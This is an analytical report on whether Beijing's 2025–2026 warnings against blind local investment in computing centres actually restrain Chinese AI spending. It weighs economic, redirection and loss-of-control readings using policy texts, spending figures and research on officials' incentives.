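# Beijing's warnings against AI overinvestment, and whether they restrain Chinese AI

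## Who pays for AI in China, and what a restraint would mean

China's central government promotes artificial intelligence and also warns local officials against overspending on it. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. A month earlier Xi Jinping had asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and economic ministries have continued to warn against duplicated projects. Officials sometimes do both at the same event. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* describes an August 2025 press conference where the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central agency that steers and approves investment, promised further subsidies for computing. At the same press conference, an NDRC official told regions to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion".

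Whether such warnings restrain Chinese AI depends partly on who is spending. A district government, a state-owned telecom company and a firm such as Alibaba buy different things with money from different sources, and Beijing has different kinds of leverage over each.

### The four kinds of spender

Estimates of the total vary widely. Bank of America expected China's AI capital spending (outlays on buildings, servers and other lasting equipment) to reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected companies to spend far more, 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion), according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Part of the gap is probably because the Renmin figure includes the three big state-controlled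 telecom operators along with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The operators' spending can count as corporate in one estimate and public in another.

The central government pays for research, sets up investment funds and issues national vouchers for computing, but the largest sums it announces are often not its own money. Its 2025 budget held 1.24 trillion yuan for all science and technology, while the "guidance fund" that the NDRC was preparing that year was meant to draw nearly a trillion yuan from regional and private investors. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres was in preparation. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced that figure to January 2025, when officials projected it as total investment over five years, so it too may include money from outside the central government.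 It averages 400 billion yuan a year, less than the Renmin researchers expected from companies in 2025. Reuters, summarising the Bloomberg report, wrote that state telecom operators would run most of the sites and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology.

Local governments, including provinces, cities and urban districts, do much of their building through local financing vehicles, companies they own that borrow and invest on their behalf. For years these vehicles built roads, housing sites and other public works. Demand for such works has slackened now that 67% of the population lives in cities, up from 50% in 2010, and the vehicles are moving into data centres and other digital projects (Li, 2025, *China LGFVs shift investment focus to digital infrastructure*). *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business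 magazine Caixin, adds that local governments issue special bonds to fund particular projects.

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the state telecom operators, build data centres across the country, rent out capacity and train some models of their own. Two of them planned to spend more on AI while cutting total capital spending, so their headline budgets alone would wrongly suggest restraint. *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power Amid AI Boom* (Ning, 2026) reports that China Mobile planned to cut capital spending by 9.5% in 2026, to 136.6 billion yuan, while raising the part for computing networks by 62.4%, to 37.8 billion. China Telecom planned a 9.2% cut overall and a sharp rise in spending on AI computing, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

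Private technology companies buy chips, servers and data centres for their cloud businesses and their own models. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, mainly because of cloud computing and data centres, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Spending has since accelerated, and Tencent nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter of 2026, to 53 billion yuan. Alibaba's capital spending grew 75% in the same quarter, to 67.68 billion, while its net profit fell 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Together the two companies spent about $17 billion that quarter. Not all of that went on AI, but Bank of America had expected all internet companies to spend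 only $24 billion in the whole of 2025.

The four budgets are also hard to separate. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, suggests that big Chinese technology companies may rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, which would let them build less. He offers this as a possible explanation that needs more research. If he is right, a central order that stopped local governments from building could also limit the capacity that private developers can rent. Regional totals may also mix public and private spending. Inner Mongolia plans to put 731.1 billion yuan into computing infrastructure, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), but its government may not pay the full amount, since companies including ByteDance's cloud arm have large data centres there.

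### How a local government supports AI

Local governments that want an AI industry can offer data-centre companies cheap land, whose supply they control, and subsidised electricity. Sinolytics, a China consultancy, estimates that the subsidies cover up to half of the electricity bill. Poorer provinces have used these incentives heavily. Guizhou, in the south-west, hosts dozens of data centres, including Huawei's largest. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) linked the province's infrastructure spending and incentives for builders to its debt burden, one of the heaviest in the country.

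Some cities subsidise construction directly. Under Hangzhou Municipal Government's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), a set of measures for the AI industry, the city pays part of the interest on loans for new computing facilities that cost at least 50 million yuan and fit the government's plans. The subsidy is capped at 1.5 percentage points of interest and 10 million yuan per company each year. Shanghai offers up to 10% of the cost of facilities that run on domestic technology.

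Computing vouchers instead lower the price of using chips. In Shenzhen, a company that trains a model on rented chips covers part of the bill with a voucher, and the firm renting out the chips then redeems it with the city. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's 2026 application guide, *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南*, limits the voucher to 50% of the bill, or 60% for start-ups, and to 10 million yuan per company. The two firms may not own one another or share an owner, which makes it harder to collect subsidies on sham contracts. According to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024), the city set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for model development and training under two-year measures that took effect in December 2024. Luo (2024), in *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry*, described the same sum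 as help with renting computing resources. That sum would cover fifty companies at the full 10 million yuan each.

Both the city of Beijing and one of its development zones issue computing vouchers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a large industrial zone in the south-east of the city, issues 100 million yuan of vouchers a year. Its guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*, sets the subsidy at up to 30% of what a company pays to rent AI chips, with a yearly limit of 20 million yuan. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) attributes 100 million yuan a year to the city government, but this is probably the zone's money. One route to the city's own vouchers is open only to projects with computing contracts of at least 20 million yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*.

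Shanghai has gone further. In the same month that Xi asked his question, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), which provided 600 million yuan of computing vouchers. By March 2026 the city was offering a billion yuan a year, according to Huanqiu's *上海宣布建立国内最大算力调度平台,先用后付、免申即享* (2026). Both Shanghai and Shenzhen also help companies apply for the national vouchers, so central and local officials may be subsidising the same firms.

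Cities also support AI through investment funds. Shenzhen announced a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics in February 2025, according to a report on the website of China's State Council. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has a 3-billion-yuan fund for information technology and also provides 128 million yuan a year in direct support, Lian (2026) wrote in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau. These funds buy stakes in companies, so a city may get its money back, which it cannot expect with vouchers.

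The most expensive option is to own a computing centre. In August 2024 the financing vehicle of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, set up a subsidiary to build one, and the first cluster, of about a thousand AI chips, went into service in March 2025. *算力风暴*, an analysis for the Chinese rating agency Dagong (Wen and Wang, 2025), puts the cost of all three phases at about 2.2 billion yuan. That is more than four times Shenzhen's annual budget for model training. The subsidiary plans to recover the cost by selling computing to local AI companies. If too few customers come, a company owned by the district will bear the loss.

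### What a computing centre is, and how to tell whether anyone uses it

A computing centre here means a data centre built to train or run AI models, which Chinese officials call an "intelligent computing centre". Its servers use graphics processors or other chips that do many calculations at once, whereas an ordinary data centre mostly stores files and runs websites. China had 788 exaflops of this capacity in mid-2025, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT, a state think tank for the telecom and technology industries. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Longgang's centre would provide ten exaflops when complete, a little over 1% of that national total if both figures use the same measure.

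The think tank's researchers say that training a large general model, one with a hundred billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or more, takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips. Telecom operators and the big technology companies build such clusters. A typical small local centre has perhaps a tenth of an exaflop of computing power. It can run finished models or adapt smaller ones for a hospital or factory, but it cannot train the models for which Chinese AI is known abroad. A central order that stopped a hundred such centres might therefore save a great deal of money without affecting the most capable models.

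Claims that local data centres stand idle rest on two measures that are easy to confuse. Rack occupancy is the share of a data centre's racks, the metal frames that hold servers, with equipment installed in them. Utilisation is the share of the installed computing capacity that does useful work. If a city builds a hall with 1,000 racks, fills 600 of them and finds customers for 30% of the computing time, occupancy is 60% and utilisation is 30%, so only 18% of the hall's potential capacity is in use. But Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, defines the "utilisation rate" as the share of racks in use and gives rack occupancy as another name for it, so a Chinese "utilisation" figure may show only what share of racks have equipment in them.

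Engineers use a narrower measure, which compares the calculations that chips perform during a training run with the most they could perform in theory. Moving data between chips takes time, which keeps this number low even when the machines run constantly. CAICT rates 40% to 50% as fairly good, so a figure in that range does not indicate idle equipment. Its researchers also found that customer demand differed widely between centres, and said those built by local governments and their companies had the most room to improve. Some do well, such as a centre in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai, which reported use above 80%.

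### What would count as restraint

Restraint here means that AI spending is lower than it would have been without central action. A speech or a warning counts only if somebody spends less because of it. Nobody can observe what spending would otherwise have been, and looking for a fall in spending doesn't solve the problem, because spending can rise and still be lower than it would have been. China's total investment fell in the first seven months of 2026, and Reuters reported that local officials were facing stricter scrutiny of their capital spending. But BOFIT noted that investment in information services and microchips rose sharply over those months.

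China's lower spending on AI data centres also does not by itself show that Beijing is restraining AI. US companies outspend Chinese ones by eight to one on the Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cites, and by about ten to one on an estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group. At least part of that gap is due to Washington's limits on chip exports and Chinese companies' tighter access to finance, neither of which is a decision by Beijing to hold AI back.

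Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether central action lowers AI spending at all, whose spending it lowers, and why Beijing acts. Evidence on one often does little to answer the others. The cancellation of a district computing centre, for example, shows that one local government spent less, but not that Alibaba did or what Beijing's motive was.

Two motives come up most often. The economic one centres on involution (*neijuan* in Chinese), the official term for competition in which firms or localities spend more and more for no overall gain. AI companies' price wars are an example. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* recounted that Alibaba once cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and that a Tencent executive spoke of "a war of a hundred models". Among local governments, involution means many cities paying for the same kind of computing centre.

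The other motive is fear of losing control of AI systems, so that they act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. This differs from the state's control over what chatbots may say about politics, although officials use similar words for both. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that regulators still focus mostly on content and information security.

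Observers interpret the warnings in three ways. The economic reading is that Beijing holds back AI spending to prevent waste, local debt and price wars as provinces crowd into the same industries. The redirection reading is that the warnings move money from scattered local projects to larger sites and better-placed companies without reducing the total. The loss-of-control reading is that officials also hold AI back because they fear humans could become unable to correct advanced systems.

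The economic and redirection readings can both fit every cancelled district centre and still differ on the national total. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, includes one by Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China that leans towards redirection. She sees planners trying to get more out of scarce chips by pooling them and stopping ill-considered local projects. The loss-of-control reading needs different evidence. Small local centres cannot train the most capable models, so that evidence would be found among the leading AI developers (the firms that train or finance those models) and in the reasons officials give when they slow one of them down.

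## What Xi and the ministries said, July 2025 to November 2026

### Xi's question, July 2025

On 14 and 15 July 2025, the Party leadership held its first Central Urban Work Conference, a national meeting on city policy, in ten years. On 17 July People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, put some of Xi's remarks to the meeting on its front page. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quoted the passage on new industries in English. Xi said that when local governments launch projects, "it's always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles" (mostly electric cars). He then asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?"

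Xi was criticising local officials, but in the published remarks he gave them no order and threatened no penalty. His language was unusually blunt and conversational. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* pointed out that state media normally print his formal guidance. In March 2024 Xi had already asked local governments to choose emerging industries that suited their own conditions and to avoid "industry bubbles". In July 2025 he named the industries, listing AI first.

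In the reported remarks, Xi gave only a general reason, that the growth of cities should follow economic laws and not a rush for quick success. A Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today described the economic background. China's output before adjustment for price changes grew 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025, the slowest rate outside the pandemic since quarterly records began in 1993. Electric-car makers were using less than half of their capacity. Energy storage (mostly large batteries) showed how such a surplus can arise. Of China's 31 provinces, 26 had published storage targets for 2025 that together came to more than double the national target. Each plan may have looked sensible to the province that wrote it, but nobody had planned for the total. Xi's question implied that AI and computing power could also be overbuilt.

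Other parts of the leadership made similar complaints that month. At a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 16 July, the State Council promised to rein in "irrational competition" among electric-car makers. Qiushi, the Party's official magazine, criticised local governments for illicit subsidies and "blind" investment in key industries.

### The text in Qiushi, January 2026

Six months later the Party published the speech in its magazine Qiushi. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at Central Urban Work Conference to be published* (2026) announced this on 15 January, the day before publication. Local officials study and cite the speeches in Qiushi, so a question printed there would carry more weight than a newspaper quotation.

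The question does not appear in the Qiushi (2026) text, which never mentions AI, computing power or new-energy vehicles. The text does include other remarks from the newspaper report, such as Xi's statement that urbanisation must not be "divorced from reality", and adds a call for "historical patience". It also includes a general form of the criticism, that cities should build on their own resources, specialise in different things and avoid "homogeneous competition". Xi describes "land finance", local governments' dependence on selling land, as hard to sustain, and tells cities to carry out existing central orders on hidden debt. Yet he asks cities for further breakthroughs in "new quality productive forces", his term from 2023 for growth led by advanced technology.

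The omission is no reason to doubt that Xi asked the question, because People's Daily would hardly invent a quotation from him for its front page. The reason for it is unknown. Xi may have asked the question off the cuff, so it was not in the prepared text. Or editors may have cut it, because a text in which Xi doubted whether every province should develop AI would have been awkward five months after the launch of AI Plus.

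To answer Xi's spoken question, a province would have to explain why it needs to be in the AI industry at all, whereas the printed text only requires a new project to suit local conditions. A province with cheap electricity, a good university or many factories could claim that a computing centre does. If Qiushi had kept the question, officials would have had a permanent text by Xi that named AI as a crowded industry. Instead, the source for the July 2025 remark is a newspaper report.

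### The planning agency's warning, August 2025

On 29 August 2025, in the same week that the State Council published AI Plus, NDRC official Zhang Kailin told reporters, "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach." Fortune linked the remark to Xi's comments in July. Zhang advised provinces to build on their own advantages, resources and industries so that their efforts would complement one another. He did not threaten penalties or specify which part of the AI industry had too much investment.

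Zhang was milder than Xi, whose question suggested that some provinces should stay out of AI. Zhang expected provinces to develop AI and wanted them to do so in different ways. A province could follow his advice without spending less, for instance by moving money from a general computing centre to AI for its own mines or ports.

The agency also promised better national planning for AI and more support for private companies that might become "dark horses", which Fortune took as a likely reference to start-ups like DeepSeek. Fortune concluded that Beijing wanted a more measured approach without slowing overall progress. It also inferred that officials hoped to avoid a repeat of the surplus in electric cars, which is consistent with Xi's mention of AI and electric cars together.

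Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, fell by as much as 11% on the day of the briefing. The drop is poor evidence that investors expected Beijing to cut AI spending, because the company had just warned shareholders that its share price had doubled in a month.

### A newspaper commentary, July 2026

In spring 2026 the leadership gave computing higher priority in its infrastructure plans. On 28 April the Politburo, the Party's leading council, listed a national computing network among six kinds of infrastructure to plan and build, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, underground city pipes and logistics. Officials now call these the "six networks".

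People's Daily again warned against a headlong rush that July, during China's main AI conference. *谋算力也应提效能* (2026), a commentary on computing power by Meng Fanzhe, also warned against a "money-burning contest" in which places pile up capacity for its own sake. DeepSeek had trained a strong model for less than a tenth of what its competitors spent, he wrote, so success in AI depends on technique as well as on the quantity of resources.

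But Meng also defended building ahead of demand. China had for years built more power stations and power lines than it needed at the time, and he said this had made today's data centres possible. In his view, some spare capacity now leaves room for later development. He also praised the computing vouchers offered by Shanghai, Guizhou and Shenzhen. A newspaper commentary is not binding, and this one would have given a city little reason to cancel a computing centre if it could find users for it.

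### The Opinions of 9 October 2026

The strongest warning came on 9 October 2026, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued Opinions on developing new quality productive forces. Despite their name, such documents are instructions. They set goals for ministries and local governments, and the ministries and provinces then write more detailed rules.

Most of the document is about expansion. *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), in the full text released by Xinhua, has nineteen numbered items. In the tenth, on AI, the leadership orders the full implementation of AI Plus, faster work on basic theory and core technology, and a stronger supply of computing power, algorithms and data. In the ninth, it calls for a single national computing network. Elsewhere it asks investors to keep increasing their funding for "future industries", including quantum technology and AI-driven robots,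 and promises to share some of the risk.

These items include a few cautions. Research facilities should be open to shared use so that institutions don't duplicate them, and regions with emerging industries should specialise and avoid involution, which officials have campaigned against since 2024. The main warnings are in the closing part, which addresses all regions and departments and then leading officials at every level. In it, the leadership forbids them to create bubbles, pursue size and completeness for their own sake, or chase novelty blindly.

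The reasons given in the Opinions are partly about older industries. Officials must establish new industries before dismantling existing ones, and must not hollow out the industrial base or leave gaps in it. A province that spent heavily on data centres while neglecting its factories would go against the Opinions even if its data centres were fully used. The concern is economic, but it extends beyond idle computing centres.

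Two sentences in the closing part go beyond advice. One strictly forbids officials to misuse policies "in the name of developing new productive forces", as Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) translates it (omitting "quality" from "new quality productive forces"). This ban applies whether or not anyone loses money. Under the other sentence, those who cause major losses by rushing into an industry or investing blindly will be held seriously accountable. Reuters took this to mean the responsible officials.

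Between July 2025 and October 2026, Xi's spoken question became a written rule that holds officials personally liable. The rule is also broader than his question, which named AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The liability clause names no industry and covers everything that counts as a new quality productive force, from hydrogen to biotechnology. The same document includes an order to increase the supply of computing power, so the safest conclusion for officials may be that they can keep building but face more personal risk if a project fails.

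It is hard to tell from the wording how much more dangerous. The clause sets no figure for a "major" loss and doesn't specify the punishment or which body imposes it. An investigator would also have to show that an investment was blind, which is difficult if the local government commissioned a study that predicted plenty of customers. Officials are also liable only after a loss. If a district computing centre such as Longgang's fails, the loss may not appear in the accounts for years, and by then the officials who approved the centre may have moved to other posts. Still, a cautious official may drop a doubtful project just because the rule exists.

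### The sentence on AI safety

The item on AI ends with a separate instruction for authorities to build systems that monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". This is a stock phrase in Chinese AI policy, and "controllable" has several meanings, so the instruction alone does not show that the leadership was thinking of a loss of human control.

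The Chinese text does not connect its warnings against bubbles with its call to control AI risks. Reuters put both into one headline and one opening sentence, so a reader could easily take them for parts of a single policy of holding AI back. In the Chinese text, the safety sentence directly follows instructions to supply more computing power and spread AI through every industry, and the warnings against bubbles come nine items later, in the part on implementation. The leadership does not give safety as a reason to invest less, nor does it ask anyone to delay or shrink an AI project because of the risks, and monitoring and emergency systems would themselves cost money.

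A later item, on market supervision, briefly calls for stronger governance of AI and biology but does not mention the level of investment either. The Opinions therefore show that the leadership wants safeguards while AI expands, but they do not directly support the view that worry about losing control motivates the investment warnings. That view could still be right if officials act on reasons they leave out of such documents.

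### How the planning agency explained the Opinions

On 20 October the NDRC held a press briefing on the Opinions. The main speaker on local investment was Ren Zhongbao, deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology. China National Radio's *国家发展改革委：发展新质生产力坚决避免“一哄而上”* (2026) reported his argument that China's regions should take different main directions because they differ widely in resources, industry, universities and capacity for innovation. A local government that proposes a major project must first show that it has the conditions for it.

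To apply this, Ren said, the agency will match provincial plans for emerging and future industries with the national ones and make provincial planning departments responsible for controlling the plans of cities and counties below them. This adds a check before any money is spent, which the liability clause alone does not provide. If the provincial departments take the task seriously, they could refuse a district's plan to build a computing centre. But Ren did not announce any limit on the number of projects or their total cost.

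He quoted the liability clause word for word and told national and local authorities to avoid "blind investment" and careless spending. He also quoted the ban on misusing policies and called it a bottom line that the authorities must hold. He added that local governments may not cross Beijing's red lines against involution and harmful ways of attracting companies.

Ren cited hydrogen as an industry where investment in some parts was overheated, and said the NDRC was drafting a plan to decide where major projects should go and what role each region should play. The broadcaster's report does not mention him announcing a similar plan for AI or computing. The hydrogen plan shows how Beijing can act on an overheated industry, mainly by allocating projects according to national need, the maturity of the technology and whether a region has the necessary resources. Such a plan could reduce total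 investment or just move it to better places.

### Xi at Ulanqab, 16 October 2026

Four days before that briefing, Xi visited a development zone in Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia with a very large data-centre industry. The city has strong winds, cheap renewable electricity and a cool climate, and it is closer to Beijing than Inner Mongolia's other data-centre locations. It is part of "East Data, West Computing", a central government programme that uses data centres in the west to serve users in the east. By August 2026 it had 190 exaflops of computing capacity, more than 90% of it for AI. If both figures use the same measure, that would be about 8% of the national AI computing total for June given in Yicai's editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026).

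Most of what Xi said there was encouraging. *推动绿色算力产业高质量发展* (2026), an article in People's Daily, reports that he told his hosts the computing industry was growing ever faster and had broad prospects. He asked them to keep their industry efficient, green and secure, and to coordinate computing with supplies of electricity and water. *内蒙古之行，总书记考察算力产业有何深意？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, adds that he wanted existing projects to run efficiently and the remaining ones finished on schedule. By then, companies had signed up for more than a hundred data-centre projects in the city.

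On the same visit, Xi gave his clearest account of what he feared. Speaking of new quality productive forces and the country's leading industries, he said that disorderly development still worried him most, according to Chinese quotations in the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026). Everyone piles in and eventually everyone scatters, he said, which does even more damage to people's enthusiasm. He also complained of involution, which he described as blind competition by places that ignore their own conditions, but he did not threaten anyone with a penalty.

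Xi's stated objection to a rush was that the collapse that follows would discourage people from developing new industries at all. He did not mention any danger from AI itself. Someone who reasons this way wants the growth to last, and might accept a slower pace now in exchange for more investment later.

Newtalk's headline presented the remark as a warning about the computing industry. The quotation is broader, although a data-centre city was a pointed place to make it. Ulanqab is unlikely to have been the target, because its projects have central approval as part of a national programme and Xi had just asked for them to be completed. CCTV's report omits the worry, so an official who relied on it alone would have heard only the encouragement.

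### Two warnings in November 2026

Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises China's banks and insurers, criticised the pattern of global AI investment at a summit of financial leaders in Hong Kong on 3 November. He said it was "overly concentrated", according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026), which took his remarks from Reuters. He said a flood of money into technology and its leading firms had increased their debts and might be driving them to expand too fast. It was also raising borrowing costs for traditional industries, he added, which left them with less to reinvest and made them more likely to default.

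Xi worried that too many provinces were entering the same industries, while Xiao worried that too much capital was going to a small number of firms. To act on Xiao's concern at home, China's regulators would have to look at lending to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which the warnings to provinces hardly affect. But Xiao announced no measure against any Chinese company. He asked policymakers in general to prepare for the economic and financial risks of AI, so his speech is weak evidence of a plan to limit AI spending in China.

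On 25 November, Study Times published an article on local computing centres, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), whose title means roughly "the supply of computing power must avoid a headlong rush". Study Times is the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so its readers include the people who approve these centres. According to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), the article also mentioned Xi's warning in Inner Mongolia.

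Study Times argued that China risks a surplus of ordinary data centres with older, low-power racks, while advanced computing for AI is scarce. The big internet companies buy the best chips and keep them fully occupied with training models and running their own services, and the income supports further investment. Companies owned by local governments have often bought middling or weak chips, which cannot keep up as large models grow.

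The article put part of the blame on the pace of technical change and part on local governments. In the early years, many local governments treated a computing centre as an "entry ticket" to the AI industry. They secured land and other resources first and bought chips without working out who would use them. Moving a customer's software to a different kind of chip is expensive and difficult, so a centre with the wrong chips cannot easily win customers later.

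The newspaper then warned about debt. A centre that finds no paying customers cannot recover what it spent on construction, chips, electricity connections and upkeep, while its chips lose value. The local state-owned company that built it then faces years of debt and poor cash flow, which could grow into a wider financial risk. This is the most specific economic argument in the series of warnings, and it applies far more to local governments than to Alibaba or Tencent, whose type of investment the newspaper presented as a success.

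Study Times said that the industry would keep growing and that the market should decide where resources go, with the central government stepping in to prevent a rush. It did not call for less computing overall or announce a new penalty.

Shares in several Chinese chip companies fell steeply in Hong Kong that day, and Biren Technology, which designs AI chips, lost 24.7%. As a competing explanation, Radar Digital noted that it was the first trading day after the announcement of an investigation into Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a supporter of the city's technology industry. An American asset manager attributed part of the losses to that news and to a general decline in Asian AI shares.

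A day later the business news outlet Yicai answered with an editorial that blamed local governments more heavily. It said rapid changes in chips and demand cause only limited losses because commercial builders allow for them, for example by writing off their equipment quickly. Local officials have different incentives, since a computing centre adds to local output and tax revenue, and companies owned by local governments tend to treat it like a toll road or a rental property that will bring in steady income for years. Yicai considered this a mistake because the industry is still finding out what kind of computing customers want. It wanted private firms to run many small experiments at their own risk, and the government to keep the market fair and stay out of business decisions.

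## The view that the restraint is economic

Economists had been making a longer version of Yicai's complaint about local officials for months. They argued that local governments build computing centres for reasons that have little to do with demand, and that Beijing should step in before the waste turns into debt. Those who read the warnings as economic rely on some form of this argument.

### AI as a replacement for property

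Sheng Songcheng, who heads the research institute of the China Chief Economist Forum, co-wrote the fullest case for this view in August 2026. Sheng, Wang and Long (2026) argue in *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* that many local governments expect AI infrastructure to replace property as the source of local growth. During the property boom, a city earned money from land sales and housing taxes and could put it into more development. The economists call the hope of repeating this with AI an "illusion".

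On this view, a computing centre does little for the town around it. Property and its suppliers once employed tens of millions of people, while a centre with 1,000 AI chips needs a few dozen. People who move into a new flat also buy furniture, appliances and perhaps a car, and a computing centre creates no such demand. Most centres earn too little to pay back the subsidies and bond money that went into them. Chips also lose almost all their value within a few years, so they can't support further borrowing for as long as buildings could.

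By the economists' count, governments and local financing vehicles make up about 35% of the investors in computing centres. Beijing has made it easier for them to build. In December 2024, seven months before Xi asked his question, the State Council's general office allowed local governments to use special bonds as starting capital for computing equipment. It also raised the ceiling on this use of bonds from 25% to 30%.

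Sheng and his colleagues want to slow local building without stopping the industry. They propose giving a region a yellow warning if its utilisation falls below 40% and a red one below 30%. Either warning would suspend approvals of new centres and cut the region's bond quota for the following year. Local governments could no longer use their budgets to cover a centre's losses, and officials who gave up a hopeless project early would get credit for it. Since the economists put average utilisation nationwide at about 30%, such a rule could halt approvals in much of the country. That would be real restraint, but the NDRC announced nothing like it at its October briefing.

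They also object to the tens or hundreds of millions of yuan a year that local governments spend on computing vouchers and construction subsidies. They argue that the same money might raise household spending far more if it went to shopping vouchers or help for poorer families.

Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, also compares computing centres to property. He writes that many local governments put up the building and wait for tenants, as a developer would. But customers increasingly want finished results, so a centre needs engineers who can tune software and fix faults. Guo expects China to be short of computing overall for the next five years, because demand for the best chips is growing faster than supply. His diagnosis supports stopping badly planned centres, but it gives Beijing no reason to reduce total computing capacity.

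Ferrario (2026), in *Chine. Des centres de données vides*, gives a harsher account and puts much of the blame on the financial system. He argues that China's banks lend according to political priorities instead of expected returns, while debts from earlier building waves keep growing. Households and small businesses bear most of the cost. If he is right, warnings to provincial officials will achieve little unless the banks also change whom they lend to.

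### Why cities choose the same industries

Most incentives encourage a mayor to build a computing centre. Construction raises local investment and output within the mayor's term and shows support for a programme that Beijing has launched. The centre may also attract companies that pay tax locally. If it fails, a state-owned company bears the loss, perhaps after the mayor has left. Hundreds of mayors can therefore build far too much in total, even if each decision is defensible.

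In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) examined what gets Chinese officials promoted. They identified 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020 in 3.7 million policy documents and government reports, and traced where each policy began and which cities adopted it. They then compared city leaders who were promoted at the end of their terms with those who were not.

Before 2013, leaders who invented policies that spread were more likely to be promoted, by 8.2% for each standard deviation in their score for inventing such policies. After 2013 that link disappeared, and leaders who adopted central policies quickly were more likely to be promoted instead, by 7.8% per standard deviation. Economic growth improved a leader's chances throughout the period, though less in recent years. A computing centre would help a leader's chances because it adds to growth and follows a central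 programme.

Cities adapted to the new incentives. Central policies rose from about 30% of an average city's policies before 2013 to 42% afterwards. A typical new central policy also reached nearly three times as many cities within three years as before.

Many of these cities were poorly suited to the industries they promoted. Luo and colleagues measured suitability by the suppliers a city already had and by where investors had put their money in the previous decade. Industries promoted under central policies suited their cities 18% to 22% less well than those that local officials had chosen without Beijing. Wind power, for example, first grew in the windy north-west. After 2013, central directives spread it to Hunan and Hubei, where weak wind and limited power lines left "ghost wind farms". Promoting an industry raised output by 29% more when the city was one standard deviation better suited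 to it, by the investment measure.

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to sort 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found about 770,000 that set industrial policy. Cities tended to follow their province and Beijing in choosing which industries to support. They followed more closely in provinces with more cities, where more leaders compete for the same promotions. Leaders with personal ties to their superiors followed less closely, perhaps because they had less need to prove their loyalty.

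Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early each began supporting an industry, to test whether imitation works. Firms in the early cities gained revenue and profit, while in late cities the gains were smaller or turned into losses. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from Stanford University, adds that productivity was also lower in the late cities. Late cities were less likely to pick an industry in which they had an advantage. They also relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, which poorer provinces now offer to data-centre companies.

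Luo and colleagues found that city leaders competing for the same promotion were less likely to adopt each other's policies, perhaps because they did not want to help a rival look good. Much of the similarity between cities comes instead from following Beijing, so Xi's complaint that local governments always propose "the same few things" was partly about a habit that his own government rewards. That habit could also make a warning effective, if officials came to believe that Beijing would now reward them for holding back.

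This research is limited evidence about AI. The policies that Luo and colleagues traced end in 2020, and the documents that Fang and colleagues studied end in 2022, before most of the rush into computing centres. Both teams studied cities and industries of every kind rather than AI alone. Fang and colleagues also call their findings descriptive, because cities that start late may differ from early ones in ways that would have hurt their firms anyway.

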